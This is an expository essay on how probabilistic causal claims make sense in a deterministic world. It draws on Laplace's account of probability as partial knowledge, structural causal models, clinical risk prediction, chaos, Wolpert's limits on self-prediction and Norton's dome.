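# Probabilistic causal claims in a deterministic world

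## Determinism, probability and causal claims

Determinism is the thesis that the complete state of the world at one time, together with the laws of nature, fixes its state at every other time. If determinism is true, the present state of the world already settles whether a given patient will have a heart attack in the next ten years. Anyone who knew that state and the laws, and could do the calculation, would not need a probability such as 30%. Yet physicians quote such figures daily, epidemiologists report that smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, and courts ask whether a drug probably killed a patient, all without first checking whether the laws of physics are deterministic.

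It is not obvious what a determinist can mean by saying that a patient has a 30% chance of a heart attack. Most of the answer concerns information. Whether the patient has a heart attack depends on a great many facts, of which the physician knows a few, and the 30% measures how far those few go towards settling whether it will happen. Making this precise requires some definitions and one short formula.

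### What determinism is

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism*, in a deterministic world a full description of the state of the world, plus the laws, logically entails everything that happens later. In most deterministic physical theories, the entailment also runs backwards, so today's state fixes yesterday's. *Chance versus Randomness*, in the same encyclopedia, gives a sharper definition that applies to theories. A theory is deterministic if any two histories it allows that agree at one moment agree at every moment.

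A partial description can leave an outcome open even in a world whose complete description leaves nothing open. The state of a patient's body does not fix the patient's future, and neither does the state of the whole solar system. The entry on determinism gives the example of Mary, who stays outdoors a little longer because a bright star catches her eye. A month earlier, the light that reached her was still outside the solar system, so the state of the solar system then did not fix how she would spend the evening.

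Determinism concerns what follows from the state of the world, while predictability depends on what somebody can know and compute. An outcome may be determined even if nobody could ever work it out, and parts of an indeterministic world may be easy to predict. The two ideas are easy to confuse, partly because Laplace introduced determinism through an imagined intelligence that knows every force and position and to which nothing is uncertain.

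Fatalism also differs from determinism. A fated event will happen whatever anyone does, perhaps because a god has willed it, whereas a determined event happens because of what came before it, including what people did. A man fated to get lung cancer will get it whether he smokes or not. If determinism holds, he may get it only because he smokes, so it is sensible to advise him to stop, although whether he takes the advice is also determined.

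Whether our world is deterministic is an open question in physics. Physicists have commonly held that quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for when an atom decays, but in 1952 David Bohm constructed a deterministic theory that matches the predictions of standard non-relativistic quantum mechanics. Even Newtonian mechanics may not be fully deterministic. The philosopher John Norton described a dome where a ball at rest on the top may stay there forever or start to slide at any moment. Both histories satisfy Newton's equations, although some philosophers doubt that the dome counts as a proper Newtonian system. To raise the puzzle about the 30%, we need only suppose that the world is deterministic.

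### Probability, credence and chance

A probability is a number from 0 to 1. The values 0 and 1 are called extreme, and all values strictly between them are called non-extreme. Philosophers often write "non-trivial" for non-extreme, and Beckers (2025), in *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, writes "extremal" for 0 and 1. People agree on the mathematics of probability but disagree about what probabilities measure.

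A credence is a person's degree of belief in a proposition. It is usually explained in terms of betting. For example, a forecaster with credence 0.4 in rain tomorrow regards odds of 3 to 2 against rain as fair. A chance is a probability held to be a fact about the world, whatever anyone believes. The standard example is the probability that a radioactive atom decays within a year. Credences can lie strictly between 0 and 1 even in a deterministic world, because people do not know everything. Philosophers dispute whether chances can too. People may also use "probability" to mean a frequency, such as three in ten members of a group falling ill. That frequency is a fact about the group and does not by itself give any one member a probability of falling ill.

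Ordinary speakers switch between these interpretations of probability. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) describes a survey in which the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer and colleagues asked pedestrians in five cities what "a 30% chance of rain tomorrow" means. Several people in Berlin and New York thought that three in ten meteorologists expected rain. A woman in Amsterdam thought the figure referred to the amount of rain, and one in Athens said that if we had 100 lives, it would rain tomorrow in 30 of them. Meteorologists mean that when conditions are like today's, it rains the next day three times in ten. This is a good answer, but it doesn't specify in which respects the other days must be like today.

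Conditional probability gives this question a form. The probability of A given B is

P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B),

provided P(B) is not 0. Since P(A and B) also equals P(B | A) × P(A), it follows that

P(A | B) = P(B | A) × P(A) / P(B).

Bayes' theorem converts the probability of the evidence given a hypothesis into the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence.

### Two kinds of causal claim

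"Smoking causes lung cancer" is a general causal claim. The claim that Jill's heavy smoking caused her lung cancer, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997), is singular. It implies that Jill smoked and had cancer, while the general claim is not about any particular person. Evidence for a general claim may be far from enough to establish a singular one. For example, a drug may raise the risk of fatal bleeding among patients at large, but a particular man who took it may have died of a bleed he would have had anyway.

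General causal claims also allow exceptions. Smoking causes lung cancer, but many smokers never develop it. This may be because physical determinism is false, or because smokers differ in relevant ways, such as in genetic susceptibility. In a deterministic world, only the second explanation is available, and it is sufficient to account for the exceptions.

Because causes are not always followed by their effects, many philosophers have tried to define a cause as something that raises the probability of its effect, so that P(E | C) is greater than P(E | not C). The definition fails as it stands. A falling barometer raises the probability of a storm without causing one, because a drop in atmospheric pressure causes both. Probability-raising is also symmetric, so if smoking raises the probability of lung cancer, lung cancer raises the probability that the patient smoked.

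Observing that a variable has some value is different from setting it to that value from outside. Setting it is an intervention, which the computer scientist Judea Pearl writes as do(x). In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018), Cheryl has a potassium deficiency on 20% of days. On those days she eats a banana with probability 0.9 and gets a migraine with probability 0.9, and on other days each has probability 0.1. Eating bananas does not cause her migraines.

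Suppose a colleague sees Cheryl eating a banana. The overall probability that she eats one is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.26, so by Bayes' theorem the probability that she has the deficiency is 0.18 / 0.26, or about 0.69. The probability of a migraine is then roughly 0.69 × 0.9 + 0.31 × 0.1, or 0.65, compared with 0.12 on a day when she doesn't eat a banana. If the colleague instead makes her eat one, whatever she would have done otherwise, her eating it is no evidence about her potassium. The probability of the deficiency stays at 0.2, and the probability of a migraine is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.26. It would also be 0.26 if the colleague took the banana away. A causal claim that something raises a risk is a claim about interventions like these, so bananas don't raise Cheryl's risk of migraine, even though a migraine is more probable when she is seen eating one.

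### Probability under partial information

Let I be what someone knows about a case. Let u stand for a possible state of the hidden factors, that is, of everything else that helps to fix the outcome. Under determinism, each u, together with the known facts, either yields the outcome E or rules it out. Write E(u) = 1 if it yields E and E(u) = 0 if it does not. Then

P(E | I) = Σ P(u | I) × E(u),

where the sum runs over all the hidden states u.

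This is the ordinary rule that the probability of E is an average of its probabilities in the hidden states, weighted by how probable each state is. Under determinism, E has probability 0 or 1 in each state, so the average is the total weight of the states that yield E. Since all the weights add up to 1, this total is strictly between 0 and 1 exactly when I leaves some weight on states that yield E and some on states that do not. The mechanism does not need to be random for this to happen.

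In a medical study, the hidden state includes many factors. Beckers quotes Pearl and Jin Tian, who list each person's physiology, history and mental attitude, and the time and manner of the exposure. They write that the distribution P(u) "summarizes our ignorance of those factors". Pearl's followers call a set of deterministic equations with such a distribution a structural causal model. In this model, each variable has a probability of 0 or 1 once all its causes have their values, and probabilities between 0 and 1 come only from the distribution over the hidden factors.

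The possible states of a lamp are easier to list than those of a patient. Suppose a lamp lights if its switch is on and its wiring is sound, or if a second circuit is live, and stays dark otherwise. The wiring is sound with probability 0.8, and the second circuit is live with probability 0.1, independently of the wiring. Together, the wiring and the second circuit have four possible hidden states.

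| Wiring | Second circuit | Probability | Switch on | Switch off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | Dead | 0.72 | Lit | Dark |
| Sound | Live | 0.08 | Lit | Lit |
| Faulty | Live | 0.02 | Lit | Lit |
| Faulty | Dead | 0.18 | Dark | Dark |

A tenant who turns the switch on, and knows only these probabilities, should add up the probabilities of the lit states: 0.72 + 0.08 + 0.02 = 0.82. An electrician who has opened the box knows which row of the table is the actual one, and says 1 or 0. Neither is mistaken, because P(E | I) depends on I as well as on E, and they have different information. But either could still get the probability wrong. A tenant who added 0.8 to 0.1 and got 0.9 would have counted the second row twice, and an electrician who had seen the faulty wire and the dead circuit and still said 0.82 would be ignoring the evidence.

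Their answers are also consistent with each other, though the electrician's are more useful. Across a thousand such flats, the tenants say 0.82 every time, while the electrician says 1 for about 820 of them and 0 for about 180, which averages about 0.82. Dawid generalises this result. Suppose one set of forecasts is based on richer information than another, and each set matches the observed frequencies in every group of cases that can be identified from its own information. Then, in the long run, the richer forecasts will average 0.4 across the cases where the poorer forecast is 0.4. Dawid concludes that someone who believes in "deep determinism" can consistently assign non-extreme probabilities as long as the determining circumstances remain unknown.

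A probability like 0.82 arises only when the tenant's ignorance leaves open whether the lamp will light. If the tenant learns only that the second circuit is live, the wiring is as uncertain as before, but the lamp lights in both remaining states, so its probability of lighting is 1.

The table also shows what "raises the risk" can mean. With the switch off, the lamp is lit only if the second circuit is live, which has probability 0.1. Turning the switch on raises the probability that the lamp is lit from 0.1 to 0.82. Within each hidden state, the switch either determines whether the lamp is lit, as in the first row, or makes no difference, as in the other three. The rise of 0.72 is the probability of the first row.

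These figures assume that the tenant's turning the switch on is no evidence about the wiring. Finding the switch already on might be evidence, however. If earlier tenants tended to leave it off when the wiring was bad, a newcomer who finds it on has some reason to think the wiring is sound, and should put the probability of light above 0.82. In the formula, this observation changes the weights P(u | I), which would not change if the newcomer turned the switch on herself.

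### What a patient's 30% can mean

A patient's risk is the same kind of number as the tenant's. Barreñada, Steyerberg and colleagues (2025), in *The fundamental problem of risk prediction for individuals*, define the risk that a clinical model estimates as the probability of the event in the subgroup of people with the same predictor values. Adding a predictor changes the subgroup and may change the risk. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Because of it, valid methods that use different risk factors can give one person very different risks, as Stern (2010) points out in *The Discordance of Individual Risk Estimates and the Reference Class Problem*.

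Dawid's example is a student, Karl, who is about to sit a statistics examination. One could take Karl's risk of failing to be the rate at which he fails his other examinations, or the rate at which other students fail statistics. Both are reasonable, but they will usually differ because the first uses information about Karl and the second uses information about the examination.

Each fact added about Karl shrinks the group of people who match him, until he is the only one left and the frequency in the group is 0 or 1. If his true risk took everything into account, it would therefore be 0 or 1. Dawid suspects that nobody who speaks of an individual's risk has such detailed information in mind. The figure might settle at some intermediate level of detail, but Dawid sees little evidence that it does.

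*Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020) presents the alternative to reading a score as a frequency among similar people. In this picture, Nature picks a probability distribution for each individual and then draws the outcome from it. If determinism is true and Nature's choice reflects the complete state of the world, each distribution puts all its weight on a single outcome. A risk of 30% would then have to come from something else, and the obvious source is the incomplete description of the patient.

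Risk estimates can also differ when they rest on the same information, unlike those of the tenant and the electrician. Barreñada and colleagues trained 59,400 models to estimate the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, and applied all of them to the same 100 patients. Every model used the same six predictors, such as age and tumour size. The models differed in the random sample of training records, the type of model, the way the team defined or filled in some measurements, and the hospital that supplied the data. Even with 10,000 training records per model, the range holding the middle 95% of the estimates for a single patient was 0.39 wide on average, and for one patient it was 0.99. Varying the random sample alone gave an average width of only 0.04. With a risk of 0.1 as the threshold for surgery, an average of 11% of the models fell on the opposite side from the majority for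 a given patient. Some of this spread reflects differences in information, since tumour size under one definition is not quite the same fact as tumour size under another, but most of it does not. If two models start from the same facts about the same woman and return 0.05 and 0.6, they assign different weights P(u | I), and at least one of them has the weights wrong.

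## Laplace: probability as a measure of partial knowledge

Two physicians may estimate different risks for the same patient because they know different facts or weigh the same facts differently. The French mathematician and astronomer Pierre-Simon Laplace described both sources of disagreement in an 1814 introduction to probability for general readers. The English translation of its sixth edition, *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (Laplace, 1902), is still the usual starting point for anyone who thinks the world is deterministic and wants to keep using probabilities.

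### The intelligence and its grounds

Laplace begins by claiming that all events, however small, follow from the laws of nature as necessarily as the revolutions of the sun. People attribute some events to chance only because they do not know the causes. He bases this on what he calls the principle of sufficient reason, that nothing can occur without a cause. He applies the principle even to the will. He argues that if a person acted in one situation and held back in another exactly like it, the choice would be an effect without a cause. He concludes that we should regard the present state of the universe as the effect of its earlier state and the cause of the next.

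He then imagines an intelligence that knows all the forces in nature and the situation of every being at one instant, and can analyse all these data. For this intelligence "nothing would be uncertain", in the past or the future. Astronomers could already make limited predictions of this kind. Alexis Clairaut, for instance, had worked out how Jupiter and Saturn would disturb Halley's comet, and predicted its 1759 return to within about a month. Laplace thought that a molecule of air follows a path as regular as a planet's, and that only our ignorance makes the two look different. He also thought that the human mind would always be infinitely far from the intelligence he had imagined.

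Laplace could not have derived the claim in this passage from Newtonian mechanics, van Strien (2014) argues in *Continuity, Causality and Determinism in Mathematical Physics*, because he could not prove that the equations of motion have exactly one solution for given positions and velocities of all bodies. The proof needs theorems about when a differential equation has only one solution, which Augustin-Louis Cauchy began to supply in the 1820s and Rudolf Lipschitz sharpened in 1876. In 1806 Laplace's former student Siméon Denis Poisson had even described a force under which a body at rest could stay where it was or start to move at any time, much like the ball on Norton's dome. Poisson reasoned that the body would stay put, since no force acts on it at its starting point, but the equation does not imply this. Laplace's wording is also loose for a theorem of mechanics, since he lists forces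 and positions but leaves out velocities.

Laplace's own argument is philosophical, and van Strien traces it to Leibniz, who held that there is always a reason why things are so and not otherwise. Some eighteenth-century writers inferred from this that nature makes no jumps, because nothing in the state before a jump would explain why one state followed rather than another. On their view, each state of the world continuously produces the next. The idea of an all-knowing calculator was also already familiar. The Marquis de Condorcet described one in 1768. Two years later, Baron d'Holbach wrote of a geometer who could show that every molecule in a whirlwind of dust moves exactly as it must, and he said much the same about the thoughts and passions of people in a revolution. Laplace first presented his version in a lecture in 1773.

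This account of Laplace's printed argument is convincing, but it less clearly explains why he believed the conclusion. Van Strien grants that the successes of astronomy supported determinism and that physicists had met no serious conflict with it. Still, determinism was a premise for Laplace, and physics had not established it. As van Strien (2021) points out in *Was physics ever deterministic?*, physicists were nowhere near deriving all phenomena from deterministic equations, in Laplace's day or for the rest of the nineteenth century.

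This does not much weaken his account of probability. He had already given it in a lecture to trainee teachers, printed in *Leçons de mathématiques données à l'École Normale en 1795*, where he goes from the necessity of all events to the measurement of probability without bringing in the intelligence.

### What knowledge adds to ignorance

Laplace writes that probability is relative "in part to this ignorance, in part to our knowledge". Someone who knew nothing about how an event might come about would have no basis for assigning it a probability of 1/3, or any other number. Laplace needs to know that exactly one of several cases will occur, and which of them would bring the event about. He must also have no more reason to expect one case than another. The probability is then the number of favourable cases divided by the total number of cases.

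His example has three urns, A, B and C. One contains only black balls and the other two contain only white. Somebody is about to draw a ball from C. For an observer who does not know which urn contains the black balls, there are three equally possible cases, one of which gives a black ball, so the probability of black is 1/3. If the observer learns that A contains white balls, two cases remain and the probability is 1/2. If the observer learns that B does too, the probability is 1.

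Nobody has touched urn C in the meantime. In the notation of the previous section, the hidden state u is the identity of the black urn, and E(u) is 1 if that urn is C and 0 otherwise. News about A or B removes a state, and its weight is shared among the rest. The 1/3 therefore follows from what the observer knows about the urns, together with the equal weights. It is not a matter of taste, and it does not describe the contents of C, which are either all black or all white.

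A draw from one urn can also be evidence about another, even though neither urn influences the other. Before any draw, the probability of getting a white ball from B is 2/3. If a ball drawn from C is white, that probability falls to 1/2, because the black urn must now be A or B. If the ball from C is black, the probability rises to 1.

Counting cases can be harder than it is in the urn examples. Jean le Rond d'Alembert had argued that a game of up to two coin tosses has three possible outcomes: heads at once (which ends the game), tails and then heads, or tails twice. Two of the three contain a head, so he put the probability of at least one head at 2/3. Laplace replied that heads at once has probability 1/2 and each of the others 1/4, which gives 3/4. They had the same data but disagreed about the weights. Laplace called assessing such weights one of the most delicate points in the theory,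 and later critics have disputed whether having no reason to favor one case over another can ever justify weighting them equally.

Two observers may also agree on a probability while knowing different things. Suppose that one knows a coin to be fair, and the other knows that it favours one side, with probability 11/20 for that side, but not which side it is. Both should give heads a probability of 1/2 on the first toss. For two heads in a row, the first observer says 1/4. The second must average over the two possible biases:

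½ × (11/20)² + ½ × (9/20)² = 101/400,

which is slightly more than 1/4. For this observer, a head on the first toss is some evidence that the coin favours heads.

The coin's bias is a fact about the coin, but it is consistent with Laplace's determinism. *Mémoire sur les probabilités* (1781) distinguishes two kinds of circumstances that produce an event. Some stay constant from one trial to the next, such as the tendency of a die to fall on one face, and these make up what Laplace calls the absolute possibility of the event. Others vary, such as the movement of the hand, and he calls these chance. The constant circumstances never produce the event alone, but together with the variable ones they fully determine it, so each single event is still "probable only relatively to us". Pearl's causal models have the same structure, with fixed mechanisms and factors that vary from case to case.

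### From events to causes

People often want to infer the constant circumstances from the events. Laplace first took up this problem in a 1774 paper. *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability* (Stigler, 1986) describes that paper as the first widely read presentation of inverse probability, which means reasoning from an observed event to the probabilities of its possible causes.

Suppose that exactly one of the causes C₁, …, Cₙ is at work, and that it has produced the event E. Laplace's rule, in modern notation, is

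P(Cᵢ | E) = P(E | Cᵢ) P(Cᵢ) / Σ P(E | Cⱼ) P(Cⱼ),

where the sum runs over all the causes. This is Bayes' theorem with causes as the hypotheses. If the causes are equally probable beforehand, the terms P(Cᵢ) and P(Cⱼ) cancel, and each cause is probable in proportion to how probable it makes the event. Laplace states this simpler version first and then adds that unequal causes need the extra factor.

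He illustrates the rule with an urn containing two balls, each of which may be white or black. Somebody draws a ball, puts it back and draws again, and gets white both times. The urn cannot contain two black balls, so either one ball is white or both are. If one is white, the probability of two white draws is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If both are white, it is 1. With equal weights beforehand, the probability of "one white" is

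(1/4) / (1/4 + 1) = 1/5,

and the probability of "both white" is 4/5. The probability that a third draw will be white is then 1/5 × 1/2 + 4/5 × 1 = 9/10.

The urn has contained the same two balls throughout, so the 4/5 measures what the observer has learned from the draws about a fact that was settled before the first draw. The 1/2 for a single draw from a mixed urn comes instead from ignorance of how the hand will move. Laplace's 9/10 combines the two.

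It also depends on the equal weights. Suppose the observer knew that somebody had filled the urn by tossing a fair coin for each ball. A mixed pair can arise in two ways and a white pair in only one, so "one white" would start out twice as probable as "both white". After the same two draws, the probabilities would be 1/3 and 2/3, and the probability of a third white draw would be 5/6. Laplace's rule gives the right answer in both cases, but only if someone supplies the starting weights. In his 1781 derivation, he simply gives each of n causes the weight 1/n. The Genevan mathematicians Pierre Prevost and Simon Lhuilier drew attention to this dependence in 1796. They observed in *Remarques sur l'utilité & l'étendue du principe* that the method for finding the probabilities of causes requires an earlier estimate of those same probabilities.

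In perhaps his best-known calculation, Laplace gives equal weight to every possible value of an unknown probability. An event that has happened n times without a failure then has probability (n + 1)/(n + 2) of happening next time. Taking history to go back 5,000 years, or 1,826,213 days, he gets odds of 1,826,214 to 1 that the sun will rise tomorrow. These odds are for someone who knows only the record of past sunrises. Laplace adds that they are incomparably greater for someone who understands what governs the days and seasons.

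### Boys, girls and foundlings

Laplace used the birth registers to apply his rule to a real question. Between 1745 and 1770, Paris recorded the births of 251,527 boys and 241,945 girls. In the 1781 memoir, he treats each birth as having the same unknown probability x of being a boy. He gives equal weight to all values of x between 0 and 1, then multiplies each weight by the probability of the recorded totals given that value, which is proportional to xᵖ(1 − x)ᵠ for p boys and q girls. The resulting probability that x is 1/2 or less is about 1 in 10⁴². Laplace concluded that something constant favours the birth of boys. The starting weights matter far less here than in the two-ball urn, because nearly half a million births would outweigh almost any reasonable choice.

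Laplace required a large number of births before he would look for a cause. In the Burgundian village of Carcelle-le-Grignon, 1,026 girls and 983 boys were born over five years. He put the probability that girls were really favoured there at 9/10, which he thought too low to justify looking for a cause. His own method actually gives about 0.83, which makes his caution even more reasonable.

Across Europe, about 22 boys were born for every 21 girls. Laplace inferred that climate made no difference, since the ratio was the same in Naples as in St Petersburg, and Alexander von Humboldt's figures from tropical America agreed. But in Paris, churches baptized 393,386 boys and 377,555 girls between 1745 and 1784, a ratio of about 25 to 24. Laplace calculated odds of 238 to 1 that some particular cause was bringing the numbers closer together there. If the European ratio is taken to be exactly 22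 to 21, the same totals give odds nearer 120 to 1, which would still have justified looking for a cause.

Laplace suspected that the city's foundling hospital brought extra girls into the Paris registers. Parents in the country and the provinces sent unwanted babies there, and he thought they found it more useful to keep the boys. The hospital's records fitted this explanation. From 1745 to 1809 it took in 163,499 boys and 159,405 girls, an excess of boys of only 2.6%, whereas a ratio of 22 to 21 would give an excess of 4.8%.

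A rough calculation shows that the hospital's intake would have an effect of about the right size. If the hospital took in children at a steady rate, some 100,600 boys and 98,100 girls arrived between 1745 and 1784. Subtracting them from the baptisms leaves about 292,800 boys and 279,500 girls, a ratio of almost exactly 22 to 21. The steady rate is a guess, so the closeness of the match is partly luck.

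The hospital's records are better evidence than the odds of 238 to 1, and they made the foundlings a credible explanation. The odds assume that births behave like draws from an urn whose proportions never change, which Laplace found to be only approximately true. From 1817 to 1822 the ratio for the whole of France was about 16 to 15, too far from 22 to 21 for the births to resemble draws from a single urn. The difference between these two ratios is larger than the deviation in Paris, so a deviation that size might have arisen without any cause peculiar to the city.

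They do not show why the hospital received so few boys. Laplace noticed that the ratio of boys to girls was also closer to equality among children born outside marriage, at about 20 to 19 in the later figures. If many foundlings were illegitimate, this could explain some of the shortage without any parents preferring to keep their sons. It could hardly explain all of it, since boys outnumbered girls by about 5% among illegitimate births but by only 2.6% at the hospital.

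On either explanation, living in Paris had no effect on the sex of a child. A woman who moved there before giving birth would not have become more likely to have a girl. The low ratio came from the way some children got into the registers, and Laplace could discover this only by looking at how children came to be registered.

### Which cause was at work?

Laplace's rule is used to infer which of several possible causes was present. Prevost and Lhuilier applied it to a question from the English physician John Haygarth: if one person in twenty escapes smallpox when exposed to it, was a child who has never had the disease ever exposed? A friend of Haygarth's had answered that the odds were 19 to 1 against the child having been exposed. Haygarth's French translator objected that if nineteen out of twenty gamblers ruin themselves at the card table, it does not follow that the odds are 19 to 1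 that a man who still has his fortune has never gambled.

A child who was never exposed was certain to escape, and one who was exposed had a 1/20 probability of escaping. By Laplace's rule, Prevost and Lhuilier therefore get 1/(1 + 1/20) = 20/21 for the probability that the child was never exposed. This is close to the friend's answer, but it assumes that exposure and non-exposure were equally probable. In a town where nine in ten children had been exposed, the answer would be 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9 × 1/20), or about 0.69.

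They also remark that the word "cause" in the rule is very broad, and that the rule works equally well for a sign and the thing it signifies. For example, one can infer from a storm that the barometer probably fell beforehand, even though its fall is only a sign of the storm. The calculation needs only the probability of the event under each hypothesis, and the hypothesis does not have to describe something that produces the event.

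Whether an effect would have happened without its cause is a separate question. The lamp from the previous section lights with probability 0.82 when the switch is on and 0.1 when it is off. A visitor who at first thought the two switch positions equally probable, and then sees light under the door, can use Laplace's rule to conclude that the switch is on with probability 0.82/0.92, or about 0.89. The tenant who turned the switch on doesn't need the rule, because she already knows its position. She may still wonder whether the lamp would have been dark if she had left the switch alone, which depends on whether the second circuit is live.

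## Why no one inside the world can know enough for certainty

Laplace's imagined intelligence has complete data, complete laws and unlimited powers of calculation. People lack all three. Missing data and calculations limit what people know about an outcome that may be fixed. But the laws themselves may leave the outcome open, in which case there would be no fixed outcome to know.

### Complete data

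The doubling map is a simple deterministic rule under which small errors grow. It doubles a number between 0 and 1 and drops any whole-number part (x → 2x mod 1). Starting from 0.2, the rule gives 0.4, 0.8, 0.6, 0.2, and then repeats. Starting from 0.2001, it gives almost the same numbers at first, but after twelve steps the first sequence is at 0.2 and the second is at about 0.61.

Each step doubles the error, so an error of ε grows to 2ⁿε after n steps. If someone measures x to within one part in ten billion, the error after 33 steps is 2³³ × 10⁻¹⁰, or about 0.86. One step later it is larger than the whole interval, and the measurement is useless from then on. Measuring ten times more accurately adds only about 3.3 steps, because 2 to the power 3.3 is about 10. A forecast 1,000 steps ahead would need about 300 decimal places, while the best atomic clocks are accurate to about 18.

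In binary notation, doubling x moves every digit one place to the left, and dropping the whole-number part deletes the first digit. The thousandth digit of the starting value makes no measurable difference at the start, but after 999 steps it is the first digit and determines which half of the interval x is in. An ordinary computer stores about 53 binary digits of a number, so if it applies the rule to 0.3, it runs out of digits after just over 50 steps and returns exactly 0 from then on.

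The unmeasured digits are hidden factors in the earlier formula. Someone who knows x to ten decimal places can usually predict which half of the interval it will be in after ten steps. After forty steps, some possible values of the remaining digits put x in the left half and others put it in the right, so the probability of each half is strictly between 0 and 1. That probability depends on how the possible values are weighted, although under some conditions the instability largely determines it.

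The planets, Laplace's model of regularity, have the same problem on a longer timescale. Henri Poincaré won a prize with a memoir, submitted in 1888, that claimed to prove certain three-body orbits stable. Before publication a colleague found an error in a key argument, and the corrected version showed that the orbits were highly unstable. A century later Jacques Laskar calculated that an error in the Earth's position grows about tenfold every ten million years. At that rate, an error of 15 metres today would grow to 150 metres in ten million years and to 150 million kilometres, about the distance from the Earth to the Sun, in a hundred million. Each further decimal digit of precision in the Earth's position extends the forecast by about ten million years.

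Better instruments would not supply all the missing data, because no signal can travel faster than light. A month before the starlight kept Mary outdoors, nobody in the solar system could have known about it.

People need data because deterministic laws usually permit many histories, and only the state of the world at some time singles one out. Chen (2023), in *Laws of Physics*, defines a stronger thesis called strong determinism, which says that the laws permit exactly one history. Some proposed theories of quantum cosmology are intended to have this feature. In such a world, a person could in principle deduce everything from the laws without measuring anything, but would still have to carry out the deduction.

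### Unlimited calculation

Pi's one-line definition contains all the information needed to determine every digit, but nobody has worked out the digit in the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal place. If someone offers a bet that it is a 7, it seems reasonable to put the chance at one in ten.

This 1/10 does not fit the earlier formula, which defines a probability as an average over hidden states. The formula assumes that the observer can work out whether each state u yields the outcome. With pi there is only one state to average over, and the observer cannot work out whether it yields the outcome. Strictly speaking, standard probability theory does not allow a credence of 1/10 here, because it gives probability 1 to anything that follows logically from what is certain.

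Standard models of knowledge have the same defect, which philosophers call logical omniscience. Wolpert (2017), in *Constraints on physical reality arising from a formalization of knowledge*, gives an example in which someone multiplies two huge prime numbers and tells an agent the product. Only one pair of primes has that product, so these models imply that the agent knows both primes, even without a computer. Wolpert rightly calls this absurd, and much of cryptography depends on people not being able to work out the primes from the product.

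For some questions, no amount of computing time is enough. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will stop or run forever. Yet each program follows its instructions deterministically and either stops or doesn't.

*Determinism Beyond Time Evolution* (Adlam, 2022) cites Peter Clark and Jeremy Butterfield, who saw no reason to count it against determinism if the future depends on the present in a way that nobody could effectively compute. The logician Richard Montague made a similar point about language. There are as many instants as real numbers, but only as many sentences as whole numbers, so nobody could deduce a separate description of the world for every instant.

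### Predicting a world that contains the predictor

Suppose a computer must display a prediction at noon of whether a lamp will be lit at one o'clock. An engineer has wired the lamp to the display so that the prediction "lit" keeps the lamp dark and the prediction "dark" lights it. Either prediction will be false, however much information the computer has and however fast it runs. The whole setup may still be deterministic, and a bystander who knows the wiring and the program can predict both the display and the lamp, as long as her prediction doesn't affect the lamp.

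From 1950, Karl Popper used arguments about self-prediction against what he called scientific determinism, the doctrine that someone inside the world could in principle predict any event as precisely as desired. *Karl R. Popper's Refutation of Scientific Determinism* (1999) discusses one of his arguments, that nobody inside the world can completely predict the growth of knowledge. If a physicist could predict today the full content of a theory that people will first discover next year, they would already have the theory, and next year's discovery would not be the first. New knowledge also changes what people do, so anyone who cannot predict that knowledge cannot fully predict people's actions either.

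The argument applies only to predicting the full content of a discovery. Someone can predict that there will be a vaccine by next winter without knowing its formula. The argument also doesn't refute determinism, since the state of the world a thousand years ago may have fixed next year's discovery even though nobody could have predicted it. Popper could refute scientific determinism this way only because he defined it to include predictability.

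Wolpert proved a more general result in *Physical limits of inference* (2007). He describes any device for predicting, observing or remembering by two functions of the complete history w of the universe. X(w) is the way the device is set up, including the question put to it, and Y(w) is its answer, which is 1 for yes and −1 for no. The device can infer a quantity Γ if, for every possible value γ, there is a set-up x such that

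whenever X(w) = x, Y(w) = 1 exactly when Γ(w) = γ.

Now let Γ be −Y, the opposite of the device's own answer. To infer Γ, the device would need a set-up in which it answers yes exactly when it answers no, which is impossible. Every device therefore has at least one quantity it cannot infer. The contrary lamp is an example.

Wolpert also shows that two devices cannot both be able to infer each other's answers if people can set them up independently. If both could, one person could set up the first device so that its answer always matches the second's, and another could set up the second so that its answer is always the opposite of the first's. No pair of answers meets both conditions.

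These proofs assume nothing about chaos, quantum mechanics or the speed of computers. They would hold in a finite, classical universe, even for devices more powerful than any computer. They require only that the device be part of the universe it is asked about. Wolpert concludes that, in a "limited sense", Laplace was wrong to think that enough knowledge of the present would allow someone to predict the future without error. The sense is very limited, because a second device may be able to infer exactly what the first cannot, and Laplace did not require the intelligence he imagined to be part of the universe.

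The theorems also don't imply that any particular heart attack is unpredictable. A forecast can affect whether someone has a heart attack, since a patient who hears that her risk is 30% may start taking statins, and the 30% will then be too high. But a physician who expects this can usually adjust the forecast to allow for it, which nobody could do with the lamp.

### When the laws leave an outcome open

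Norton's dome raises a different problem, because even complete data and unlimited calculation would not be enough to predict what happens on it. Norton (2008), in *The Dome*, defines its shape by

h = (2/3g) r^(3/2),

where r is the distance from the top along the surface, h is the vertical drop and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a point of unit mass sliding without friction, the force along the surface is √r. Newton's second law then becomes

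d²r/dt² = √r.

If the mass starts at rest at the top, it may stay there forever, with r = 0 at all times. It may also stay there until an arbitrary time T and then slide off, with r = (t − T)⁴/144 from then on. The second derivative of this r is (t − T)²/12, which is the square root of r, so this motion also satisfies the law. The initial state and the laws do not fix T or the direction in which the mass slides.

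An equation of motion has only one solution for each starting state if the force satisfies a Lipschitz condition, meaning that the difference in force between two nearby points never exceeds some fixed multiple of the distance between them. Under this condition, a difference between two histories can grow exponentially but no faster, which allows chaos but keeps a difference of exactly zero at zero. Near the top of the dome, the ratio of force to distance is √r/r, or 1/√r, which has no upper limit, so two histories can agree exactly at first and later diverge. Someone who knew the exact starting value could predict the doubling map forever, but even exact knowledge of the state of the mass on the dome would not be enough to predict when it would move.

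The failure of determinism on the dome is not enough to produce a probability like 30% either. Norton points out that Newton's theory assigns no probabilities to the different outcomes, so it can't be used to calculate how probable it is that the mass will move in the next minute. *Assigning probabilities to non-Lipschitz mechanical systems* (Vanpoucke and Wenmackers, 2020) considers a family of such shapes, but assigning them probabilities requires adding something to Newton's laws.

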